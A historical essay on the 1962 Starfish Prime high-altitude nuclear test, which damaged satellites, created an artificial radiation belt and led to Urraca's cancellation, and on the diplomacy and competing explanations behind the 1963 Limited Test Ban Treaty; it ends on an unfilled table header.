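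| Satellite | Launched | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ariel 1 | 26 April 1962 | Worked only intermittently after 13 July |
| Transit 4B | November 1961 | Stopped transmitting on 2 August |
| TRAAC | November 1961 | Stopped transmitting in mid-August |
| Telstar 1 | 10 July 1962 | Broke down after about four months, recovered, and failed for good by 21 February 1963 |

The evidence is strongest for Transit 4B and TRAAC, because engineers were monitoring the output of the satellites' solar cells. The output had been falling slowly under natural radiation, then dropped sharply on 9 July. TRAAC's last day is slightly uncertain, since Hess gives 14 August (day 226 of the year) and Hoerlin gives 12 August (day 224).

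Telstar is a more complicated case. Its solar cells were a tougher type, and its electronics failed instead. Hoerlin had heard that engineers irradiated a replica to find the fault, then sent a command switching the satellite to a back-up circuit. *Starfish and Apollo (1962)* (2016), an article on a spaceflight history site, says only that Starfish Prime probably contributed to the failure. Soviet explosions in late October had also added electrons along Telstar's orbit shortly before it broke down. Carney, writing for the National Space Society, dates its final failure to February.

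This helps explain why published counts differ. Hoerlin and Hess count three satellites, all in orbit at the time of the explosion, that lost power from their solar cells. Adding Telstar makes four. Stassinopoulos says that seven were lost within months, and others have repeated that figure. But he does not list them, and he calls Telstar the first to fail, although the other three had failed before it. The higher total may include satellites that stopped working later for less certain reasons, such as Injun I, which stopped in December 1962. Its designers had given it a power supply that could tolerate more damage, and Hess cites it as a satellite that survived well.

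The belt was also a danger to astronauts. About 3 × 10^7 electrons per square centimetre deliver a dose of 1 rad, so an unprotected person in the worst region would have received some 30 rad every second. Hess calculates that good shielding could cut the dose by a factor of about 5,000. In an hour, an astronaut behind such shielding would receive

(10^9 × 3,600) ÷ (3 × 10^7 × 5,000) = 24 rad

A dose of about 500 rad kills most people, so astronauts could pass through the belt but could not stay there for long. Low orbits were much safer. NASA estimated that a six-orbit flight a week after the explosion would have exposed an astronaut to about 1 rad. When an astronaut made such a flight that autumn, the belt had weakened and he received well under that.

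Hess also warned that a country could make a belt more than a thousand times as intense as Starfish Prime's. Such a belt could keep astronauts out of large regions of space for long periods and severely limit the use of satellites.

### The electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion in space also produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radio energy lasting less than a millionth of a second. Gamma rays from the bomb knock electrons out of air molecules between 20 and 40 km above the ground, and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths. Because this happens almost at once over a huge area, the electrons act like an enormous radio transmitter. The electric field at the ground can exceed 10,000 volts per metre.

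John Malik, who wrote the chapter on the pulse in Hoerlin's study, lists modest damage in Hawaii. Some street lights went out on Oahu, and a microwave relay station on Kauai probably failed. The pulse also damaged some radio receivers and the instruments scientists used to study the upper atmosphere. Apart from the relay station, the telephone system had no reported trouble. Repair shops saw no apparent increase in broken radios or televisions, and the rockets launched to study the explosion kept sending data. Gutierrez adds that the pulse interrupted radio broadcasts and set off an emergency siren.

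Much of the equipment in 1962 used vacuum tubes, and Malik expected later equipment with solid-state circuits to be more vulnerable. The mild effects in Hawaii are therefore a poor guide to what a similar explosion would do now. They are also weak evidence that the effects surprised the planners, because Malik cites no forecast of the damage to compare with the actual effects.

### Lovell's protest

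Some scientists had objected before the test. In May 1962 Bernard Lovell, who directed the Jodrell Bank radio observatory in England, told Britain's Institute of Strategic Studies that governments should carry out such experiments only by agreement with the international scientific unions. Otherwise, he said, the United States might start "the militarization of space and the destruction of astronomy on Earth". He was also protesting against Project West Ford, an American military plan to put a belt of copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals. The American socialist politician Norman Thomas sent the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, a telegram urging international consultation before the explosions.

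When Lovell's speech appeared in print about four months later, he added a note saying that the explosion had "enormously confused the study of the natural radiation belts". He feared that a few more explosions would force scientists to give up studying the natural belts before they understood them. The British journal *Nature* published several editorials expressing similar views.

He turned out to be partly right. Hess acknowledged that scientists could no longer tell whether the explosion had changed the natural electrons, because there were so many artificial ones. Telstar reached a region of space that other satellites could not, but only after the bomb had contaminated it.

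But the artificial electrons also let scientists measure how long particles stay in the radiation belts, which they had previously only been able to estimate. This is hard to measure in the natural belts because new particles constantly replace those that escape. After Starfish Prime, scientists could watch a large group of electrons disappear. Hess considered this a very important contribution, and Hoerlin thought the scientific gains outweighed the damage. Hess still wanted future experiments to involve international cooperation and to use small explosions in places where the electrons would disappear quickly.

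### The cancellation of Urraca

Starfish Prime's clearest effect on policy was the cancellation of another test, Urraca. Los Alamos wanted to set off a low-yield explosion 1,300 km up, more than three times as high as Starfish Prime, to learn how explosions behave in an almost perfect vacuum and to try out methods of detecting secret tests in space. Kennedy had agreed on 8 May to include Urraca in the test series.

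Urraca was already in trouble before Starfish Prime. The Defense Department gave priority to its own high-altitude shots, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff said Urraca must not interfere with them. Critics saw no serious military use for an explosion so far out. On 24 May senior officials discussed whether to drop one of the space shots, probably Urraca. According to Ogle, they kept it, apparently because McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, argued that the president would not want to seem to give in to British scientists.

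After the first Starfish rocket failed, the schedule became a serious problem. John McCone, who had moved from the AEC to head the CIA, attended a meeting with Kennedy on 20 June. His *Memorandum for the Record* (McCone, 1962) says that Urraca would "in all probability" be cancelled because it would extend the test series into August. Bundy's record, the State Department's *Memorandum of the President's Decisions, June 20*, says that Kennedy was still reconsidering the shot and that it could not take place before 4 August.

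On 10 July, the day after Starfish Prime, Kennedy approved preparations for Urraca, with a target date of about 6 August. The government later cancelled the test to avoid further damage to satellites, according to the State Department editors' notes to McCone's memorandum. Hoerlin attributes the cancellation to James Webb, the head of NASA, who persuaded Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, that future nuclear explosions should take place at lower altitudes, and reportedly also spoke to Kennedy himself.

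The accounts disagree about when the cancellation happened. The editors place it before 6 August but do not give a day. Hoerlin writes that the loss of two or three satellites added to NASA's alarm, as did claims by Bell scientists in September that more than half of the electrons had stayed trapped. Only Ariel 1 and Transit 4B had failed by 6 August, and the September claims came too late to affect a decision made by then. Hoerlin may have combined NASA's early objections with later ones, or the final decision may have come later than the editors thought. The editors are more explicit about the date, but these sources firmly establish only that the cancellation came after 10 July.

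Starfish Prime's effects are still the best explanation for the decision to cancel Urraca. Scheduling problems had nearly led to its cancellation in June, but Kennedy revived it in July, and both the State Department's editors and Hoerlin connect the final cancellation with satellites. Another rocket failure may have made it easier to give up the shot. On 25 July the launch of Bluegill Prime, one of the Defense Department's priority shots, went wrong and the crew destroyed the missile. The next high-altitude launch was not until October.

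Hoerlin thought the cancellation was a mistake. He called NASA's reaction "highly emotional" and wrote that Urraca would have added less than 1 per cent to the electrons already in the artificial belts. He had lobbied hard for the shot in June 1962, so he was not a neutral judge, but his figure is plausible because Urraca's yield was much smaller than Starfish Prime's. However, he was writing in 1976, when scientists had largely settled how many electrons Starfish Prime had left behind. In summer 1962 their estimates still varied enormously, and the weapons laboratory asking for another shot had just been badly wrong about the previous one.

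### The tests that followed

The United States carried out four more high-altitude tests between 19 October and 3 November 1962. All four exploded far below Starfish Prime's altitude and had lower yields. Hoerlin found no evidence that the three highest, Checkmate, Bluegill and Kingfish, created a lasting radiation belt.

The Soviet Union did not show the same restraint. It set off high-altitude explosions on 22 October, 28 October and 1 November, and each created an artificial belt. The first two came during the Cuban missile crisis. NASA launched the satellite Explorer XV on 27 October to study the electrons from Starfish Prime, and within hours it was recording a new belt from the second Soviet explosion.

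At their peak, the Soviet belts were about a hundredth as intense as the one from Starfish Prime. They also faded within weeks, because the explosions were further north and most of the electrons entered the outer region, where they escape quickly. Hess knew of no published Soviet measurements of any artificial belt, and American scientists did not know whether the Soviet Union had satellites in orbit to observe its own tests.

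## How was the 1963 treaty reached, and what did it ban?

The idea of banning only the tests that each side could check from a distance was already more than three years old when Starfish Prime first damaged a satellite. In January 1959, after the new seismic data from Nevada, John McCone of the AEC urged Secretary of State Dulles to propose a ban that left out underground tests. Dulles refused because the Soviet Union could then break off the talks and leave the United States with all the blame.

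### The limited bans that Moscow refused

By April 1959 the talks had stalled over whether the Soviet Union could veto inspections, and Eisenhower made a similar offer himself. In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev* (1959), dated 13 April, he suggested phasing in a treaty, starting with a ban on atmospheric tests up to 50 km. He thought this phase would need only a simple control system, without automatic on-site inspection. The 50 km limit would have ruled out the 1958 test Orange, but not the higher Teak or Starfish Prime.

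Khrushchev insisted on a comprehensive ban, but Burr and Montford report that he made a concession on the veto in his reply of 15 May, proposing a fixed number of inspections that would not require a vote. He argued that the number could be small because the mere possibility of a visit would have a "sobering effect". The two sides argued over the number for the next four years.

Kennedy and Macmillan made the second offer on 3 September 1961, two days after the Soviet Union resumed testing. They proposed a ban on atmospheric tests that each country would check with its own instruments. Khrushchev formally refused on 9 September. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, write that Moscow would accept only a comprehensive ban. Khrushchev also made an end to testing conditional on a German peace treaty and complete disarmament, according to *Khrushchev Blames West for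 Soviet Nuclear Tests*, a digest of old news reports by Realtime1960s. Accepting the offer would have meant abandoning the Soviet test series, which had just begun and would include a 50 Mt explosion seven weeks later.

That November the Soviet government proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, along with an indefinite moratorium on underground tests, without inspections, while the countries developed a control system. The United States and Britain rejected the proposal in early 1962. The American threshold proposal of 1960 had also covered tests in space, so both sides had discussed banning them well before Starfish Prime.

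On 27 August 1962 the Western governments presented two draft treaties in Geneva, a comprehensive ban and, as a fallback, a ban limited to tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. The comprehensive draft dropped the seismic threshold and left the number of inspections open. By then Project Vela, the Pentagon's research programme on detecting tests, had found that the Soviet Union had fewer small earthquakes than American experts had estimated. Burr and Montford write that secrecy had kept the overestimate hidden for years.

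Starfish Prime had happened seven weeks earlier, but Burr and Montford link the drafts to the Vela findings, the deadlock over inspections and fears that more countries would get nuclear weapons. They say Moscow quickly rejected both drafts because it objected to foreign inspection and international control posts. Those objections explain its rejection of the comprehensive draft better than its rejection of the limited one. On 28 September, Khrushchev (1962) wrote to Kennedy that he still wanted an end to "nuclear tests of all kinds", with automatic seismic stations to check compliance. A limited ban would also have left the United States free to test underground, where it had the most experience.

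### Three inspections or seven

Khrushchev wrote again on 19 December, after the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that with that danger past, the two governments could "solve a far simpler question" and end nuclear testing. He offered two or three on-site inspections a year, although his government had refused all inspections since late 1961. He also suggested three sites in the Soviet Union for unmanned seismic stations, known as "black boxes".

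Khrushchev believed he was matching an American offer. He understood that Arthur Dean, an American negotiator, had told a Soviet deputy foreign minister in October that two to four inspections would be enough. Dean denied this and his interpreter supported him, but no American record of the conversation exists. In his reply, published as *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy said the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten.

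Kennedy also objected that all three proposed stations were outside the main earthquake zones. Stations inside those zones could identify more events as earthquakes, leaving fewer for inspectors to investigate. He asked for several stations near Kamchatka and Tashkent. On 7 January Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations, but he wrote that inspections were unnecessary and that he had accepted a few only to reach an agreement.

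American, British and Soviet negotiators met in New York later that month. Kennedy had authorised his chief negotiator, William Foster, to settle for five inspections, but the Soviet side would not go above three. In March Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he "would add not a single one", and that the West wanted inspections in order to send in spies. Soviet security police had recently caught Oleg Penkovsky, a military intelligence officer who had passed secrets to the Americans and British. American officials had also spoken openly of the intelligence they hoped inspectors would gather. Khrushchev later wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

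| Date | Inspections a year sought by the West | Inspections a year offered by Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | 12–20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8–10 | 2–3 |
| April 1963 | 7 | 3 |
| July 1963 | No number stated | None |

Daley describes both three and seven inspections a year as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The earlier American figure of 20, however, came from a rule that inspectors would visit one in five of the unidentified seismic events above the proposed threshold, which implies about 100 such events a year.

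A simple calculation shows what was at stake. Suppose that 10 of those 100 events were secret tests and that inspectors chose sites at random. With three inspections, the chance of visiting at least one test site would be

1 − (90 × 89 × 88) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98) ≈ 27 per cent

With seven inspections, the chance of catching at least one test in a secret series would be about 53 per cent. The chance of catching a single secret test would be only 3 per cent with three inspections and 7 per cent with seven. Real inspectors would have picked the most suspicious events instead of choosing at random, and the Vela findings meant there were fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for tests. But inspectors might have reached the right place and found no proof. Seven inspections would have made a series of secret tests considerably riskier, but could not have ruled out an isolated one.

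The two sides also disagreed about what to negotiate first. In a joint letter of 15 April, Kennedy and Macmillan (1963), in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, wrote that Moscow wanted to start by agreeing on the number of inspections, while they wanted to settle how inspections would work. They suggested a quota covering several years, which inspectors could use more flexibly, and offered to send senior representatives to Moscow. Khrushchev agreed to receive them.

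### The return to a limited ban

Support for a limited ban was growing in Washington. At the end of May, 34 senators proposed a resolution in favour of one, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. They wanted the United States to stop testing in the atmosphere and under water even if Moscow refused. The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a comprehensive ban without a threshold because they thought it would invite cheating. In June their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, suggested that they might find an atmospheric ban easier to accept.

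On 10 June, in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy called for better relations with the Soviet Union and announced the Moscow talks. He also promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. A Pentagon account, the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, gives a practical reason for the promise. American officials thought a new Soviet test series was about to begin, and the United States could not be ready to run its own until summer 1964. Khrushchev later told Harriman that the speech was the best by any president since Roosevelt.

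Kennedy's stated aim was still a comprehensive ban. When officials met on 13 June to prepare for the talks in Moscow, Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador there, raised the idea of a limited ban. Several others doubted it would do much to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. At about the same time, Khrushchev told the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, that a partial ban might be possible.

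Khrushchev said publicly in East Berlin on 2 July that his government would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water because the West was blocking a comprehensive one. He claimed that he had made the same proposal before and that the West had responded by demanding large-scale inspections. In fact, the Western offer of September 1961 had required none, and the Soviet proposal two months later had included a moratorium on underground tests. He now dropped the moratorium but called for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, without making clear whether the test ban depended on it.

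### Ten days in Moscow

Averell Harriman, an experienced diplomat who had known Khrushchev for years, led the American delegation, and Lord Hailsham, a cabinet minister, led the British one. Harriman's instructions were to seek a comprehensive ban first and accept a limited one if that failed.

They met Khrushchev in the Kremlin on 15 July. *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Harriman's account of the meeting, reports that Khrushchev began by ruling out all inspections, including the two or three he had offered before. When Harriman assured him that the United States did not want to spy, Khrushchev compared this to a cat promising to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room with the cat, but Khrushchev replied that it would take the bacon as soon as the person looked away.

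Hailsham proposed a meeting of scientists to discuss how to detect tests, but Khrushchev saw no need for one if the treaty left out underground tests. Carl Kaysen, a member of the American delegation, told Kimball and Boese that his colleagues had telephoned geophysicists they knew in Moscow, but nobody had answered.

At the same meeting, Harriman said a limited ban would ease fears that atmospheric tests would harm future generations. Khrushchev said it would reassure the public that atmospheric contamination would stop, which he called a "big thing", but would not end the arms race. He wanted the non-aggression pact for that. Harriman and Hailsham said they had to consult their allies, and the two sides merely mentioned the pact in their final communiqué.

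The Soviet draft treaty included France, which had sent nobody to the talks. Khrushchev agreed to remove the reference to France but reserved the right to return to the question if France refused to join. The Western draft made an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, which the AEC hoped to use in public works such as a new Panama Canal. Khrushchev thought world opinion would not understand the exception, and the Americans soon gave it up. The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July.

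### The treaty's text

The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1964) prints the five short articles. They set up no inspections, control posts or international organisation. Article I contains the ban, and each part of it closes off a different way round the treaty:

- **The basic duty.** Each party must "prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" nuclear explosions anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. A government therefore has to stop others from testing on its territory as well as refrain from testing itself.
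- **The explosions covered.** The ban applies to any nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion". The State Department account on Atomic Archive explains that this includes peaceful explosions, because other countries could not easily tell them from weapons tests without additional controls.
- **The three environments.** Paragraph 1(a) covers the atmosphere, everything beyond it "including outer space", and under water, both in territorial waters and on the high seas. It sets no upper limit on altitude, unlike Eisenhower's offer of 1959.
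- **Debris crossing borders.** Paragraph 1(b) covers explosions in "any other environment", which in practice means underground. A country may test there unless the explosion causes radioactive debris to be present outside its territory. The text gives no minimum amount of debris. It adds that this rule does not stand in the way of a later treaty banning all tests.
- **Helping others.** Paragraph 2 forbids a party from "causing, encouraging, or in any way participating in" a banned explosion anywhere. A party therefore cannot avoid the ban by helping a country outside the treaty to test.

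The treaty does not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war. Senator William Fulbright, chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, told the Senate it was "not a ban-the-bomb treaty", according to the Congressional Record's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

Amending the treaty requires approval from a majority of its parties, including all three original ones, so the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain can each block an amendment. The treaty has no end date. Under Article IV, any party may leave with three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests.

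The withdrawal clause took some of the hardest bargaining in Moscow. The White House needed one to win over the Senate, and wanted it to mention nuclear explosions by other countries, mainly with a Chinese test in mind. Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, rejected any mention of explosions, possibly because it would have suggested that the United States was pressing Moscow to restrain China. The Americans had thought an earlier Soviet version made withdrawal too easy. The two sides settled on allowing withdrawal over "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject, which could hardly mean anything but nuclear explosions.

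### Checking from a distance

In his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Kennedy (1963) wrote that the treaty banned "only those nuclear tests that we ourselves can police". Other countries can detect an explosion in the atmosphere by sampling the air for radioactive debris carried by the wind, or by using instruments that pick up the explosion's pressure wave and burst of radio energy. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, American acoustic sensors recorded the first explosion almost immediately. Analysts first estimated its yield at 150 kt, compared with a later figure of 100 kt, but they did not need an exact yield to know that a test had taken place.

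Sound from an explosion travels long distances under water. Electrons from an explosion in space can reveal it, as they had after the Soviet tests of October 1962, but detection in space was less developed. In 1959 Eisenhower had left space tests out of his offer until the two sides could work out how to check for them. In August 1963, after the signing, Adrian Fisher of the US arms control agency was still urging the Pentagon to deploy detection satellites. He thought having them in orbit would also help deter cheating.

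An underground explosion can leave nearly all its debris in the rock. Its main long-distance signal may look like an earthquake, and setting off the bomb in a large cavity, known as decoupling, could weaken that signal. The treaty didn't cover underground tests, so it didn't need inspectors. Khrushchev had long argued that each country's own instruments were enough, so he had no reason to object to relying on them in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater.

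Kennedy told the Senate that a country considering a secret test could never be sure of escaping notice, though he did not claim that detection was certain. He added that any tests a country did hide could not overcome the American ability to retaliate. He considered a small, undetected violation less dangerous than unlimited testing by both sides.

### The Senate's approval

The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty on 12 August, on four conditions that became known as the safeguards: an aggressive programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing, and better detection of foreign tests. They worried that the Soviet Union was ahead in very large weapons and that "euphoria" would weaken Western vigilance. But they concluded that the treaty's advantages outweighed these concerns, partly because it would deepen the split between Moscow and Beijing.

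Kennedy accepted the conditions and, at the suggestion of the Senate's two party leaders, restated them in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963), dated 10 September. He promised that underground testing would be "vigorously and diligently carried forward" and that the United States could resume atmospheric tests at once if the Soviet Union broke the treaty. Staying ready to resume atmospheric tests cost between $1.6 billion and $3 billion before Congress ended the programme in 1993.

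Edward Teller still opposed the treaty. His main technical objection to a comprehensive ban had been that the Soviet Union could test secretly underground, but this treaty allowed underground tests. He now argued that the United States needed atmospheric tests to develop defences against missiles. According to Fulbright, Teller was the only witness who did not think the treaty's advantages outweighed its risks. Fulbright was leading the case for approval, so his count may have favoured his own side.

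Other opponents distrusted the Soviet government. The Congressional Record (1963) shows Senator Frank Lausche confronting Secretary of State Dean Rusk with a long list of agreements that he said Moscow had broken. Rusk did not dispute the list. He replied that violations would be easy to detect, and that Moscow had already worsened its quarrel with China by agreeing to the treaty. He said the senators should ask whether American interests would be safe even if the Soviet Union cheated. Lausche decided they would not be safe and announced that he would vote against the treaty.

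Fallout was prominent in Kennedy's public case for the treaty. In a television address on 26 July, he listed four main benefits: an end to contamination from atmospheric tests, lower tensions, fewer new nuclear powers and greater American security. Fallout was also the third of ten points in his message to the Senate. He told senators that the treaty would greatly reduce the danger, but that he could not promise it would end fallout.

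The same message does not mention satellites or artificial radiation belts. In the Senate, the Preparedness Subcommittee counted the loss of further data on high-altitude explosions among the treaty's military disadvantages. Its chairman, Senator John Stennis, opposed approving the treaty.

The Senate rejected proposed reservations to the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963). On 24 September it approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, which was 14 more than the two-thirds majority required.

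## Did the surprises cause the treaty?

By July 1963 the United States and Britain had offered Khrushchev a ban that exempted underground tests three times, in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and he had refused each time. The West's willingness to accept a partial ban therefore needs a different explanation from Khrushchev's decision to agree to one. Historians have proposed five main causes of the treaty: public fear of fallout, persuasion by scientists, relief after the Cuban missile crisis, the wish to keep nuclear weapons from China and West Germany, and a sense on both sides that they had tested enough. Most accounts combine several of them.

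A good explanation has to account for why the treaty came more than nine years after Castle Bravo, why the parties agreed in July 1963, why the treaty left out underground tests, and why the Soviet Union consented.

### Fallout and public pressure

Robert Williams and Paul Viotti, whom the Nuclear Museum quotes, call the treaty "a direct response to growing public and scientific concern" about environmental damage. Robert Divine's *Blowing on the Wind* (1978) follows the American argument over fallout, from the Bravo test to 1960, and shows how it made testing a political issue. Lawrence Wittner, in *Resisting the Bomb* (1997), argues that governments that wanted to keep testing gave way because a worldwide protest movement made testing politically damaging.

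In *Political Fallout*, Higuchi (2020) describes fallout as one of the first global environmental crises and argues that it became unacceptable through a long struggle over how uncertain the risk was, whether people should have to bear it, and what governments should do about it. In June 1956, American and British scientific committees issued reassuring findings on genetic damage but disagreed about the cancer risk from strontium-90. Campaigners in both countries used the disagreement to demand a precautionary halt. Between 1958 and 1960, scientists and residents in places such as Minnesota and Wales tested local food and found unusually contaminated wheat and milk. Officials had to admit that their assurances had too little science behind them.

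The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) began campaigning in the United States in 1957, and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament followed in Britain in 1958. Alexander Akalovsky, an American interpreter at the talks, told ADST (2016), an oral history archive, that there were big demonstrations in 1958, especially in England. In November 1961, after the Soviet Union resumed testing, thousands of American women joined a one-day protest called Women Strike for Peace.

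American opinion on testing was less steady than the protests suggest. In 1957 Gallup found that about 63 per cent of Americans favoured stopping hydrogen bomb tests if every other country did too. In July 1961, with the moratorium still in force, it found Americans about two to one in favour of resuming US tests. The treaty had wide public approval by September 1963, but Burr and Montford credit this partly to a White House campaign after the signing, so it is poor evidence of what caused the treaty.

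Private records are better evidence that opinion mattered to the leaders. In May 1954, less than three months after Bravo, Eisenhower told the National Security Council that "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". He thought accepting a moratorium would put the Russians in a difficult position. In April 1958 Dulles asked whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States", and warned that it could lose Japan, Germany and Britain as allies. Kennedy delayed atmospheric tests until April 1962, and even then he worried that one planned for Nevada would produce a mushroom cloud that people could photograph. These remarks concern America's reputation more than anyone's health, but fallout had done much to damage that reputation.

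The nine-year gap does not disprove this account, because scientists needed years to measure worldwide fallout and campaigners needed years to organise. However, a government could also respond to public pressure with proposals it expected the other side to reject. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, lists the contest for public opinion among the obstacles to the 1958–61 talks, along with doubts about verification and domestic pressure to resume testing. Akalovsky believed that the Soviet leaders kept pushing for a ban because they knew the United States would not accept it.

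Fear of fallout also does little to explain why agreement came in 1963, since that fear was already strong in 1958. In October 1961 the UN General Assembly urged the Soviet Union not to explode its 50-megaton bomb, but the Soviets exploded it anyway.

Norman Cousins, an American editor who had helped found SANE, was one link between the protest movement and the final talks. He met Khrushchev secretly several times from 1962 to try to get past the dispute over inspections. Kennedy's speech at American University in June 1963 included some of Cousins's wording. Cousins helped restart the talks as a trusted go-between, but he could not force either leader to agree.

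### Scientists as persuaders

Other scholars give more credit to experts. Emanuel Adler argues that American arms control specialists developed a shared set of ideas that later spread to the Soviet Union. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) emphasises contacts between Soviet and Western scientists and the access that some Soviet scientists had to their leaders. Benjamin Greene's *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate* (2007) examines the advisers who gave Eisenhower an alternative to the advice of the AEC and the Pentagon.

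The case is strongest for 1958. That March, a panel led by Hans Bethe reported that by the end of the year the United States should be ahead in nearly all weight classes of nuclear weapon. It also found that monitoring stations, inspections and overflights could police a ban on all but small underground tests. Burr and Montford describe the report as a significant step in the advisers' effort to win Eisenhower over. In August, Eisenhower told Lewis Strauss, by then the former AEC chairman, that the agency's position offered nothing but "an arms race into the indefinite future".

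Scientists also made a partial ban workable. According to Higuchi, American opponents of arms control developed underground testing to contain fallout without ending weapons work, and Soviet scientists later developed their own techniques. This helps explain the nine-year gap, because in 1954 neither side yet had an established way to test underground, so a ban on open-air tests would have stopped almost all testing.

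Andrei Sakharov recalled in his memoirs that in 1962 he passed a colleague's proposal for a partial ban to the minister in charge of Soviet nuclear weapons work, and heard that the leadership was interested. But the Soviet government rejected a partial ban later that year. Experts had given Khrushchev a workable basis for an agreement well before he decided to use it.

### Relief after the missile crisis

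On 27 October 1962, during the missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy with terms for removing the missiles from Cuba. He added that a settlement could "make it easier to reach agreement on banning nuclear weapons tests", according to *Scientific Federal Agencies & the United States Negotiation* (2017). In December, replying to a later letter, Kennedy wrote that perhaps only the people responsible for nuclear weapons "fully realize the awful devastation their use would bring".

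According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, public opinion alone probably could not have produced the treaty. The essay credits the shock of the crisis and Khrushchev's political desperation. He needed to escape the cost of the arms race and raise Soviet living standards, and his domestic reforms depended on lower international tension.

The letters show that both leaders connected the crisis with a test ban. Yet almost nine months passed between the end of the crisis and the agreement in Moscow, and for most of that time the talks went badly. McCone recorded that Rusk asked at a meeting on 17 April 1963 whether the Soviet government really wanted a treaty. Khrushchev rejected a limited ban until late spring. The crisis probably made both men more willing to reach an agreement, but it gave them no particular reason to ban some tests and allow others.

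### China and West Germany

Some of the most direct evidence about Kennedy's motives concerns China. Burr and Richelson (2000–01), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, quote him telling the National Security Council on 22 January 1963 that "our primary purpose" in the talks was to halt or delay China's development of nuclear weapons. He expected China to be America's main antagonist from the late 1960s. In July he told Harriman to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest and said a nuclear-armed China would be "more restrained". Wang (2020) also sees the treaty as an attempt to use the Soviet quarrel with China to stifle the Chinese programme.

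A partial ban was poorly suited to this purpose. *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr, 2010) reports that in July 1962 Defense Secretary McNamara told Kennedy an atmospheric ban would have a "more limited" effect on the spread of nuclear weapons than a comprehensive one. That October a senior CIA official predicted that China would go ahead with its programme and that Moscow probably could not stop it. Kennedy had said in January that a treaty without China would "not be very meaningful", and in June he told Macmillan that the United States would have to resume testing once China tested. China refused to sign and exploded its first device in October 1964, but the United States kept to the treaty. Concern about China is therefore a better explanation for why Kennedy wanted a test ban than for why he accepted a partial one.

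China helps more to explain why Khrushchev agreed. A Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping broke off bitter ideological talks in Moscow around the time Harriman arrived. In a telegram of 18 July, which appears in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Harriman suggested that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign, which might leave China as "the only nation refusing to cooperate on this highly emotional subject". A few days later, the Soviet foreign minister's wife told the American ambassador that the ban would be a way to call China to account when it tested its first bomb.

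This is American reporting about Soviet motives, and Harriman called his own idea a theory. Still, the theory fits the timing well. It also depends on the fallout controversy, because refusing to sign could isolate China only if people in many countries already objected to atmospheric tests.

Marc Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* (1999) treats the treaty as part of a wider settlement centred on West Germany, in which that country would not have its own nuclear weapons, American troops would stay there, and Moscow would accept the situation in West Berlin. The historian Francis Gavin, quoted by the Strauss Center (2013), similarly calls the treaty a way for the two powers to signal that "they respected each other's status quo".

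The West German government's reaction fits this reading. Time's *Cold War*, a report on the Moscow negotiations, describes the government's fear that a test ban and a non-aggression agreement would raise East Germany's diplomatic standing. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer complained to McNamara that Washington had not consulted him.

The Soviets had long worried about a West German bomb, however. In March 1958 State Department officials already thought that Moscow probably saw a test ban as a way to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons without giving up much itself. That worry cannot by itself explain why Moscow agreed to a partial ban in July 1963. It also gave Moscow a reason to prefer a comprehensive ban, and Moscow did prefer one until it would have meant accepting foreign inspectors.

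### Had both sides tested enough?

The two powers exploded more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, and may have felt able to stop because they had learned what they needed. Soviet behaviour fits this explanation. On 8 September 1961 a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usatchev, told an American official that his country had carried out only 70 tests, compared with more than a hundred by the United States. Khrushchev formally refused a partial ban the next day. By summer 1963 the Soviet Union had completed two years of heavy testing, so it would have given up less by accepting the same offer.

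The American records that Burr and Montford collected fit less well. Bethe's panel had expected an American lead by the end of 1958, and in 1961 another scientific panel saw no urgent need to resume testing. But the Joint Chiefs were still arguing in April 1963 that superiority required "an energetic test program in all environments", and American officials expected another Soviet test series that summer.

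The United States could now continue testing underground. Around July 1962, McNamara advised Kennedy that an atmospheric ban would let the country keep testing without worrying about Soviet cheating. This is a reason to exempt underground tests, and it applies even if neither side had tested enough.

### Why underground tests stayed legal

Governments that mainly wanted to end fallout would ban open-air tests and could still allow underground ones. Governments that mainly wanted a ban they could police without inspectors would do the same, because open-air tests produce the most fallout and are the easiest to detect. How governments treated tests that were harmful but hard to detect, or easy to detect but fairly harmless, is therefore better evidence of which aim mattered more.

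| Kind of test | Worldwide or regional fallout | Detection from a distance in 1963 | Under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
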